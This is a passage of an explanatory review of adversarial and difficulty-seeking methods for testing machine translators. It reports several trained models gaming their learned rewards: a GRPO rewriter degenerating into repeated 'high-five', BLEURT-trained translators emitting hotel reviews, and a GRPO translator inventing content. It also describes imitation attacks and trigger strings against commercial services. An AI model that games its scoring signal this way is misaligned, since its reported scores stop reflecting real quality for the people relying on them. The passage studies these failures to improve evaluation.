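Another weakness is that the reward reaches its limit of 2 as soon as a score has fallen by 0.4, and Sentinel's scores have a wider range than CometKiwi's. The average fall was 0.45, so many rewrites must have reached the limit, after which making a sentence harder added no reward. The checkpoint also appears in the list of models as "sentinel-ref-mqm", which suggests a variant trained on reference translations instead of sources. If that label is correct, the experiment is weaker evidence of how the source-trained version would perform.

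The failure is only partial, since the average CometKiwi score fell in two of the four rewrites that the paper prints from this agent. In the telephone keys example, the Helsinki translation's score fell from 0.73 to 0.22, while NLLB's rose from 0.58 to 0.68.

### From slang to "high-five"

Training on both translators went wrong in another way. The paper follows one sentence through training: "This will be the year that Guinness loses its cool. Cheers to that!" The table shows part of each rewrite, the average CometKiwi score and the difficulty term that follows from it:

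| Training step | From the rewrite | CometKiwi | Difficulty term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "loses its cool" | 0.570 | |
| 500 | "mystique is bound to lose its edge" | 0.645 | −0.375 |
| 1000 | "starts to lose its fizz" | 0.600 | −0.150 |
| 1500 | "the Guinness mystique goes flat" | 0.585 | −0.075 |
| 2000 | "gets its mojo whacked" | 0.495 | 0.375 |
| 2500 | "this lowdown's the year Guinness goes flat" | 0.355 | 1.075 |
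| 3000 | "high-five", seven times over | 0.265 | 1.525 |

Until step 1500, the rewrites of this sentence were easier to translate than the original, which already contains an idiom. The last rewrite receives four times the difficulty reward of the one at step 2000, although it no longer mentions Guinness.

The constraints were too weak to stop this. Repeating "high-five" presumably loses 0.8 points for similarity, but the difficulty term is 1.15 higher than at step 2000. The length term may even have been at its maximum, because the original has 13 words, and the seven repetitions and the six dashes between them also count as 13 if the program splits words at spaces. Much then depends on the classifier of well-formed English, whose training may not have prepared it to judge such a string.

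The most common pair of neighbouring words in the original WMT25 texts was "go to", which occurred 29 times. In the agent's rewrites at step 3500, "high high" occurred 1,965 times, "high stake" 242 times and "stake high" 214 times. Zogaj and colleagues therefore used step 2000 for all of this agent's results, as the latest point at which the text was still natural and varied. Choosing that step requires someone to watch measures outside the reward, because the later agents scored better on the reward's main term.

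By step 2000, the agent had already begun to insert the same few idioms into many texts. "Low key", "real deal" and "dead set" were among the five most frequent word pairs, with 27 or 28 occurrences each, and none of them was in the top five in the original texts.

The reward does not discourage the agent from reusing the same phrase, because GRPO compares a rewrite only with other rewrites of the same sentence. A phrase that lowers the score wherever it appears is rewarded each time, however often the agent has used it before. The scorers that limit this agent also never change, whereas RL-attacker's discriminator kept learning.

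### A weakness of the translator or of the scorer?

Zogaj and colleagues suggest that the overused phrases could point to things that translators handle especially badly, but they leave the analysis to others. This is quite possible for "dead set" or "real deal", because a small translator may well translate such idioms word for word. The low score for a string of high-fives could also be CometKiwi's mistake, since its training data probably contained few such sources.

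Other research shows how badly learned scores can fail when a model is trained to raise them. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models to raise one metric at a time. When they trained an English–German model on BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15 per cent while its BLEU score fell to zero. For 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences, the model produced one of two nearly identical German texts praising a hotel's location and staff. BLEURT gave such a text 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a".

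Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translator's training data, which made such sentences easy to produce, and suspect that BLEURT's training data had a similar bias. BARTScore, which rates a translation by the probability another model assigns to it, gave high scores to endless repetitions of "Mallorca!". Training on COMET, which was more robust, raised COMET scores by 13 per cent and two related metrics by about 10 per cent, but lowered BLEU by 15 per cent.

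In *RIVAL*, Li and colleagues trained a network to score GPT-4o's translations of video subtitles above those of a smaller model. It distinguished the two with 99.5 per cent accuracy. When they trained the smaller model against this score with GRPO, the reward rose steadily, but the model started adding content that wasn't in the source and ended up worse than one trained only to imitate GPT-4o's translations. The scoring network had been trained on the model's early outputs and couldn't score the later ones reliably. To address this, they retrained the scorer and the translator in turn, much as Zou and colleagues did with their discriminator.

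Real improvement and exploitation of the score can also occur together. The translator Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the language pairs at WMT25. Human raters placed it lower in most of them, and gave it 3.2 points out of 100 for Egyptian Arabic, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Kocmi and colleagues think this may be because its developers had used GRPO with two automatic scorers, one related to the scorers in the ranking and the other a version of a method used there. Human raters still judged it the best of the smaller open systems in ten language pairs.

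A hotel review can't be a translation of "123", so the high score proves that the metric is wrong. The rewriter's low scores don't prove this by themselves, because the translations of its strange sentences may really be bad. To check, one could have a person translate the collapsed rewrites and score the results with CometKiwi. If a correct translation also scored 0.25, the scorer would be at fault. The paper reports no such test, and its human ratings cover only the agent from step 2000.

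Yan and colleagues made training more robust by mixing in the ordinary translation loss and by combining several metrics. The rewriter's score is averaged over two translators, but CometKiwi scores both, so the average still depends on a single metric.

### The translators were small

The translators tested were a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB and Helsinki's OPUS English–Italian model. Peters and Martins had found systems of these kinds more sensitive to typos than GPT-3.5. At WMT25, human raters gave a version of NLLB with more than five times as many parameters 53.5 points for translation into Serbian and 24.1 for Icelandic, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94.2 and 77.6.

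So the experiment doesn't yet address the complaint that motivated it, that existing test sets are too easy for the strongest systems. Those sets aren't too easy for the small NLLB, whose German translations of the unedited passages averaged only 56.5. Zogaj and colleagues don't report how a strong translator handles the rewrites, or whether the rewritten sets separate good systems better than the originals do. A sentence that is equally hard for all systems is no more useful for comparing them than one that is equally easy.

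Strong systems may well mistranslate some of the rewrites. In a set of English-to-Russian linguistic tests at WMT25, even the best systems translated fixed phrases too rigidly and carried over the English word order. But an agent trained directly against such a system would get a noisier reward. According to *North Small Translate*, once errors become rare, differences in xCOMET, a relative of CometKiwi, depend more on the metric's bias toward certain words than on actual errors. GRPO enlarges small differences within a group, so the agent might learn that bias long before it found a mistranslation.

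## Can the same failures be found without reinforcement learning?

Several methods can often find the same failures without reinforcement learning, either by trying out edits on each sentence separately or by searching the web for texts that already translate badly. The main difference is in computation. Training an editing agent takes a lot of compute but using it takes little, while a search has to start again for every new sentence.

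It is harder to say which approach finds more real failures. Gradient search is the only alternative that Zou and colleagues ran on the same sentences as RL-attacker. Studies of the other methods compare them with random edits, simpler searches or plain prompting, but not with RL-attacker, DexChar or the GRPO rewriter.

### Trying every replacement

Unlike RL-attacker, which learns from thousands of sentences which tokens to edit, the search by Zhang and colleagues starts afresh on each sentence. For every word, the program lists ten possible replacements, the word's nearest neighbours in the embeddings of BERT, a public language model. A parser removes candidates that would break the grammar. Because the embeddings come from BERT, the program needs only translations from the system under test.

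The program tries every candidate in every position and runs each version through a round-trip translation. It keeps the replacement that lowers the round-trip BLEU score most, then repeats until it has replaced a fifth of the words. In a 20-word sentence, the four replacements could take 740 round trips (200 + 190 + 180 + 170).

This greedy procedure never reconsiders a choice, so a local search follows. It undoes one replacement at a time and tries others, in case a different combination works better. To save time, some of its steps look only at the five unchanged words with the highest saliency, defined as

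S = 1 − P(word | rest of the sentence),

where BERT supplies the probability. If BERT gives "committee" a probability of 0.9 in its context, the saliency is 0.1. A high saliency means that many other words would fit or that the phrasing is unusual, and Zhang and colleagues expect such positions to be easier to attack. Other steps undo a replacement at random so that the search doesn't get stuck.

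These are the results for a Chinese–English Transformer on one test set, where unedited sentences came back with a BLEU of 70.9:

| Search | Round-trip BLEU lost | Minutes per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions, best word | 48.1 | 0.34 |
| Best position and best word | 65.3 | 2.87 |
| The same, then local search with saliency | 66.0 | 8.23 |
| The same, then local search without saliency | 67.1 | 25.47 |

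Choosing the position well matters a great deal, which supports learning positions, as RL-attacker does. The local search adds less than a point and nearly triples the running time.

The search lowered the score by 66 points out of 70.9, but it chose each edit using the same score that measured the edit's success. It will therefore also have picked edits that the back-translation model got wrong or returned as a synonym. There are no human ratings to show how much of the loss was the translator's fault.

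Structure-invariant testing, which He, Meister and Su published in 2019, instead treats an unexpected change in a translation's structure as a sign of failure. It replaces one word in a sentence with a similar word of the same grammatical kind, which should leave the structure of the translation unchanged. The program then parses the translations and reports those whose structure has changed most. It reported 64 suspected bugs in Google Translate and 70 in Bing's translator from 200 sentences. The method needs neither a reference nor a way-back model, but it misses errors that leave the structure intact. For example, it would miss the error in the election sentence that got the same Chinese translation whether Biden had won or lost.

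### Reaching commercial translators

A developer can run 740 translations per sentence on a local system, but an outsider has to send them to a service. The outsider can instead search on a local translator and hope that the edits also work on the service. Zhang and colleagues edited sentences to make their own translators fail, then sent them to two online services. Round-trip BLEU fell from 41.8 to between 17 and 19 on Baidu, and from 38.2 to about 15 on Bing. The careful search contributed little to this drop, since edits from the version that chose positions at random lowered Baidu's score to about 20 and Bing's to between 17 and 18.

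The edited sentences could be odd. In one, dysentery patients may cause thousands of deaths. Bing's English translation leaves out the patients and says that outbreaks can cause the deaths, which is unfaithful to the source but makes better sense.

A local copy of the service gives better results than an unrelated translator. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, sent about 4.5 million English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran and trained a translator on each service's German output. They estimated that the data could cost as little as $10. Each copy scored within 0.6 BLEU points of the original on a standard test set.

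The copy's parameters are available, so an outsider can use gradients again. The search estimates the effect of each replacement much as the gradient search in Zou and colleagues' tests did, but then runs the copy to check the 50 most promising candidates at each position. Wallace and colleagues used this search to cause a specific error, in which a word of the German output became its antonym. It worked on the copies for 77 to 88 per cent of 200 sentences, usually by changing about a tenth of the tokens. Of these successes, 22 per cent also worked on Google, 12 on Bing and 23 on Systran, or roughly 19, 10 and 18 per cent of all the sentences tried.

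An ordinary translator, trained on public data instead of Google's output, produced attacks that transferred to Google only 8.8 per cent of the time. Copying Google therefore helped, but it took at least as many queries as training many agents. RL-attacker needs about 90,000 translations, a fiftieth of what the copy needs.

Some of the errors were serious. Google kept the figure when a cry for help in the heat mentioned 100°F, but when the search changed it to 102°F (about 39°C), Google wrote 22°C. However, an edit can also reverse the translation without causing an error, by changing what the source means. Wallace and colleagues stopped the search from inserting the antonym or its synonyms, but this excludes only the most obvious cases.

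They also looked for phrases that break the translation of any sentence. Adding the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times made Systran's output almost unrelated to its earlier translation. The BLEU score between the two was 5.5, compared with about 60 when seven random tokens were added. Another string made Bing drop whatever followed it in 76 of 100 cases. No user would type these strings by accident, so they are more useful to an attacker than to someone looking for everyday errors.

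A service can make copying less useful by sometimes returning a different but acceptable translation, chosen to push the copy's training in the wrong direction. In a simulation, this lowered another attack's transfer rate from 38 per cent to between 27 and 32.5 per cent, but it also made the service's own translations somewhat worse.

A search can also query the commercial translator directly if it needs few translations. In *Translate your gibberish*, Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2023) allowed 1,000 translations per search on DeepL, Google and Yandex. Among the roughly 43 billion (33⁷) possible strings of seven Russian letters, they looked for ones that aren't words but that the service translates into English words. The search favored strings to which a language model assigns a very low probability and whose translations it assigns a high probability.

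The method stores a probability for every string without listing them all. It uses a tensor train, which is a chain of small tables, one for each letter position. The product of the tables gives the probability of a string. At each step, the method draws 50 strings, has them translated, and adjusts the tables to make the best five more likely. This resembles training a policy in reinforcement learning, which also raises the probability of actions that scored well, but the method starts learning from scratch in each search.

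DeepL translated ощуъиъв as "Feelings", and Yandex translated здблоьп as "hello". Eleven of the 33 best strings for Google came out as "Kommersant", the name of a Russian newspaper. All 11 begin with ъ, the newspaper's emblem. Many other strings were spelt out in Latin letters, which is a reasonable response to gibberish.

This search finds a different kind of failure than the agents do. A translator that produces meaningful text from nonsense may still translate real sentences well. Chertkov and colleagues came closest to testing real text when they joined 49 of the strings, which DeepL turned into English phrases. DeepL then failed to translate some of these phrases back, and once returned nothing.

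### Revising a text after reading its translation

Newer methods look for sentences that are hard for current language models, as the GRPO rewriter was meant to. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MT-breaker, in which one language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) reads a text with its translation and revises the text to make it harder to translate. The translator translates the new version, and the model receives that translation before it revises again. After ten revisions, a quality estimator scores all the versions, and the program keeps the one with the worst translation. Each text therefore takes 11 translations and ten calls to the language model.

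The procedure imitates how people search for errors. Zouhar and colleagues watched seven specialists look for weaknesses in a machine translation system. After finding a small error, six of them kept changing the same input to provoke a bigger one.

In one example, a pilot plans to practise "stalls and slow flight". In a later version, the pilot practises "coffin corner", a narrow range of safe speeds at high altitude, to "nail it on the checkride". "Checkride", which means a test flight, is translated into German as "Prüfungsfahrt", which suggests a driving test. The revision changed what the pilot practises, but the new sentence makes sense and the translation error is real.

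The test used 100 English texts from WMT24, five target languages and four translators, among them Google Translate and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Below, higher scores mean better translations or more natural English. A prompted Gemini model supplied the judge's score, and a language model also rated naturalness:

| Texts | Judge's score | MetricX | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original WMT texts | 89.8 | 87.3 | 92.9 |
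| Prompt only, worst of ten | 73.9 | 72.9 | 54.2 |
| MT-breaker, starting from WMT texts | 67.5 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| MT-breaker, starting from nothing | 45.4 | 57.9 | 29.8 |

MT-breaker's revisions of real texts are harder to translate than the worst of ten prompted texts according to one scorer, but not according to the other. The revisions are much more natural, though, and as varied as the originals. When the language model was simply prompted for difficult sentences, with no text to start from, it kept repeating a few themes. It produced "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and stories about geese and gargoyles.

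Giving the model the quality scores as well as the translations didn't help. When it started from real texts, the judge's score was 69.2 if the model received the quality scores and 67.5 if it didn't. Zouhar and colleagues think the model kept working on whichever version had scored worst, even when further changes to it didn't help. An RL agent gets only scores and needs thousands of them. MT-breaker's model can read the mistranslation itself, so it may immediately identify which word caused trouble. It doesn't carry this over to the next text, because its parameters stay the same.

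### Searching without any translations

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) uses Sentinel, the network that predicts from the source text alone how well it will translate, to guide its search without querying a translator. Sentinel's parameters are public, so the search can compute its gradients while the translator under test stays a black box.

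The search keeps a set of 50 candidate texts, called the beam, and aims to make the following sum as small as possible:

D + 20 · G + 50 · C.

D is the quality that Sentinel predicts. G is small when a classifier labels the text grammatical, and C is small when the text resembles the rest of the beam. At each step, the program uses gradients to pick the 200 most promising single-token replacements for each text. It then draws 64 changed versions of every text, about 3,200 in all, and computes the sum for each. It keeps the best 50 and adds 15 random ones for variety.

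One variant replaces whole words only with other whole words. The other first allows pieces of words, which produces nonsense, and then runs a second beam search to make the text more predictable for a large language model. For example, the first search turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today", and the second turned that into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." Sentinel rates the last sentence as harder than the original, though nothing in it seems difficult to translate.

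The GRPO rewriter had learned to exploit Sentinel by joining short sentences into very long ones. Beam search can hardly lengthen sentences because it replaces tokens one for one, and its texts stayed at about 17 words on average. Their translations still got worse on xCOMET, an independent score. The average over five languages and three translators fell from 0.93 to 0.86 with whole-word replacement and to 0.82 with the two-phase search.

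Much of this drop could come from damage to the English. Kalikman and colleagues also replaced two words at random with other common words. Averaged over the same languages and translators, this lowered xCOMET to about 0.75, further than either search did. Like the random typos that Zou and colleagues tried, this shows that lowering a score is easy if the text doesn't have to make sense. The significance of the searches' lower scores therefore depends on how much sense the texts they found still make.

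### Do people agree that the translations got worse?

Thirteen annotators rated versions of 25 of these texts from 1 to 5. They judged how grammatical the English was, how likely it was to appear online, and how well NLLB had translated it:

| Texts | xCOMET | Grammar | Plausibility | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.93 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Automatic paraphrases | 0.88 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
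| Two words replaced by a prompted model | 0.86 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Beam search, whole words | 0.86 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Beam search, two phases | 0.82 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The xCOMET scores come from the larger automatic test. The translation ratings fell by 0.3 and 0.4 points, with an uncertainty of about 0.3 on each average, so the evidence for worse translations is weak. The two-phase texts were about as predictable to the language model as the originals, but people rated their grammar 1.6 points lower, which is strong evidence that the English got worse. The second search seems to have made the texts predictable to the language model without restoring their grammar.

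Still, some of the translation errors are real. NLLB translated "a sorry investment" into Spanish as an investment that had looked like a failure at first. In another case, it left out a sentence that it had translated correctly before the edit.

Professional annotators checked MT-breaker's revisions of the WMT texts for Czech and German. They marked errors in translations by Gemini 2.5 and, for comparison, by professional translators. A score based on these errors fell from 93.8 to 86.8 for Gemini and from 92.8 to 88.2 for the human translators, while an overall rating fell by 2.7 and 2.2 points respectively. Most of the added difficulty therefore affects anyone who translates these texts, and the rest is specific to the machine.

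The automatic judge's score for Gemini had fallen by 18 points on the same texts. The human ratings showed a much smaller drop, but the scales differ, so the gap doesn't measure the judge's error. The effect was concentrated in Czech, where the error-based score fell by 11.6 points, compared with 2.4 in German.

Texts that MT-breaker wrote from scratch were harder still, but the translators often left them untranslated. This happened with 53 per cent of these texts for German and 4 per cent for Czech, compared with 3 per cent and zero for the revised WMT texts.

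### Choosing texts instead of changing them

Texts from real web pages need no grammar constraint, but the few that translate badly are hard to find. Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, used a language model to generate about 3,200 narrow topics. To test a topic, their program searches the web for a text on it, translates the text with several systems and has Gemini 2.5 Pro score the translations. Difficulty is 100 minus that score. Testing 25 texts on every topic would mean repeating this process 80,000 times.

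They treat the choice of topic as a multi-armed bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each topic is a machine, and its payout is the difficulty of the text drawn. There is only one state, because no draw affects the next, and there is nothing to edit. The program follows a fixed rule. It tries a new topic with a probability of, say, 0.7. Otherwise it draws another text from the topic with the highest average difficulty so far, up to 25 texts per topic.

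After 4,500 queries, about 6 per cent of the total, the ten topics this rule selected were almost as difficult as the true top ten. Xu and colleagues put the cost of 20,000 queries at $104, mostly for web searches. They report an average difficulty of 19.7 for the resulting top ten, compared with 16.3 for random sampling.

The hardest topic was the difference between prison and jail, with a difficulty of 39.5. The hardest part of WMT25, its speech transcripts, scored 17.3 even though its texts were about five times as long. This comparison favours the search because it sets the hardest of 3,200 topics against whole sections of a test set. The translator also may not be at fault, since German commonly uses "Gefängnis" for both places and a person would have trouble with the distinction too.

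An automatic error analysis of 250 of the texts classified 48 per cent of the errors as terminology, 42 per cent as accuracy, and the rest as fluency and style. These are plausible weaknesses of current systems, and are quite different from the failures on misspelt words that DexChar found in small Transformers.

The search can exploit its scorer just as an agent can, even though it changes no text. When Xu and colleagues guided it with MetricX, difficulty according to MetricX rose from 17.3 after 2,000 steps to 20.1 after 20,000, while difficulty according to the Gemini judge fell from 6.5 to 5.7. When they used the Gemini judge as the guide, difficulty reached 23.6 according to that judge and rose slightly, to 12.7, according to MetricX. They recommend averaging the two scores or ending the search when the score not guiding it stops improving. Zogaj and colleagues had to stop their rewriter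 early for a similar reason.

Difficult topics are partly shared between translators. The ten hardest topics for Gemini had an average rank of 10 for Google Translate and 31 for Gemma 3, compared with 5.5 if all three had the same ten hardest topics. Difficult topics are less often shared between languages. The ten hardest for German ranked 345th on average for Chinese, which is still well within the harder half of some 3,000 topics.

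MT-breaker's revisions transfer to other translators in a similar way. Those aimed at Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered average quality scores by 11.9 points for Gemini, 10.8 for Google Translate and 5.8 for OpenAI's o4-mini. Texts revised against four translators at once were harder for each of them than texts aimed at one of the others. The GRPO rewriter also did better when it trained on two translators. Zouhar and colleagues still warn against using texts aimed at one translator to compare it with others, because the test would be biased against that translator.

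People can look for difficult texts without any automatic score. The *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) collects examples that contributors submit on a platform where they can see the output of current models. Two linguists labelled a subset by what makes the source difficult, and a language model then labelled the whole collection. The most common labels included metaphors, cultural knowledge and words with several meanings. These overlap with the devices that Zogaj and colleagues suggested in their rewriter's prompt.

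### When is training an agent cheaper?

The searches differ in what they need and in what they produce:

| Method | Needed from the translator | Cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-saliency local search | translations | 8.23 minutes per sentence | 66.0 of 70.9 round-trip BLEU points lost |
| Structure-invariant testing | translations | 200 original sentences plus their variants | 64 and 70 suspected bugs |
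| Imitation attack | about 4.5 million translations | from $10 for the data | 12–23% of successful antonym attacks transfer |
| Tensor-train search | translations | 1,000 translations per search | gibberish that translates into words |
| MT-breaker | translations | 11 translations and ten revisions per text | judge's score falls from 89.8 to 67.5 |
| Difficulty-guided beam search | nothing | about 204 GPU-hours for 700 texts | xCOMET falls from 0.93 to 0.82 |
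| Bandit search | translations | $104 for 20,000 queries | difficulty of 19.7, against 16.3 at random |

The results use different measures, so they can't rank the methods. Costs are easier to compare. If training an agent costs F, using it costs a per sentence and a search costs s per sentence, the two cost the same at

n = F / (s − a) sentences.

Zou and colleagues trained RL-attacker for about 30 hours, or 1,800 minutes. These estimates of n assume that the searches by Zhang and colleagues would run at the same speed on the same hardware, that the trained agent's editing time is negligible, and that both kinds of edit are equally useful. The full local search takes 8.23 minutes per sentence, so n is 1,800 / 8.23, or about 219 sentences. For the greedy search without the local search, n is about 627, and for the version with random positions, it is about 5,300.

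Someone who pays a service per translation would count translations instead. Suppose training the agent takes 90,000 translations, and each sentence afterwards takes two, one before the edit and one after. The greedy search would need up to 741 for a 20-word sentence, including the original, so the agent becomes cheaper after about 122 sentences (90,000 / 739). MT-breaker needs only 11 per text, so the agent becomes cheaper than MT-breaker after 10,000 texts (90,000 / 9). This leaves out MT-breaker's ten calls to a large language model, which may well cost more than the translations.

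The GRPO rewriter's output is closer to MT-breaker's, but the number of translations used to train it has to be assumed. If each of its 2,000 training steps scored 64 rewrites with one translator, training would take 128,000 translations, and the rewriter would need fewer translations in total than MT-breaker only beyond about 14,000 texts. The beam search experiment produced two sets of 350 texts, and the MT-breaker experiment started from 100. Searching needs far fewer translations for test sets of that size, but only a trained agent is practical for editing the 1.3 million training sentences that Zou and colleagues used.

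These figures also apply only if the translator stays the same. If a developer trains a new agent after each update, they spend the fixed amount F again each time, whereas a search can start on the new version immediately.
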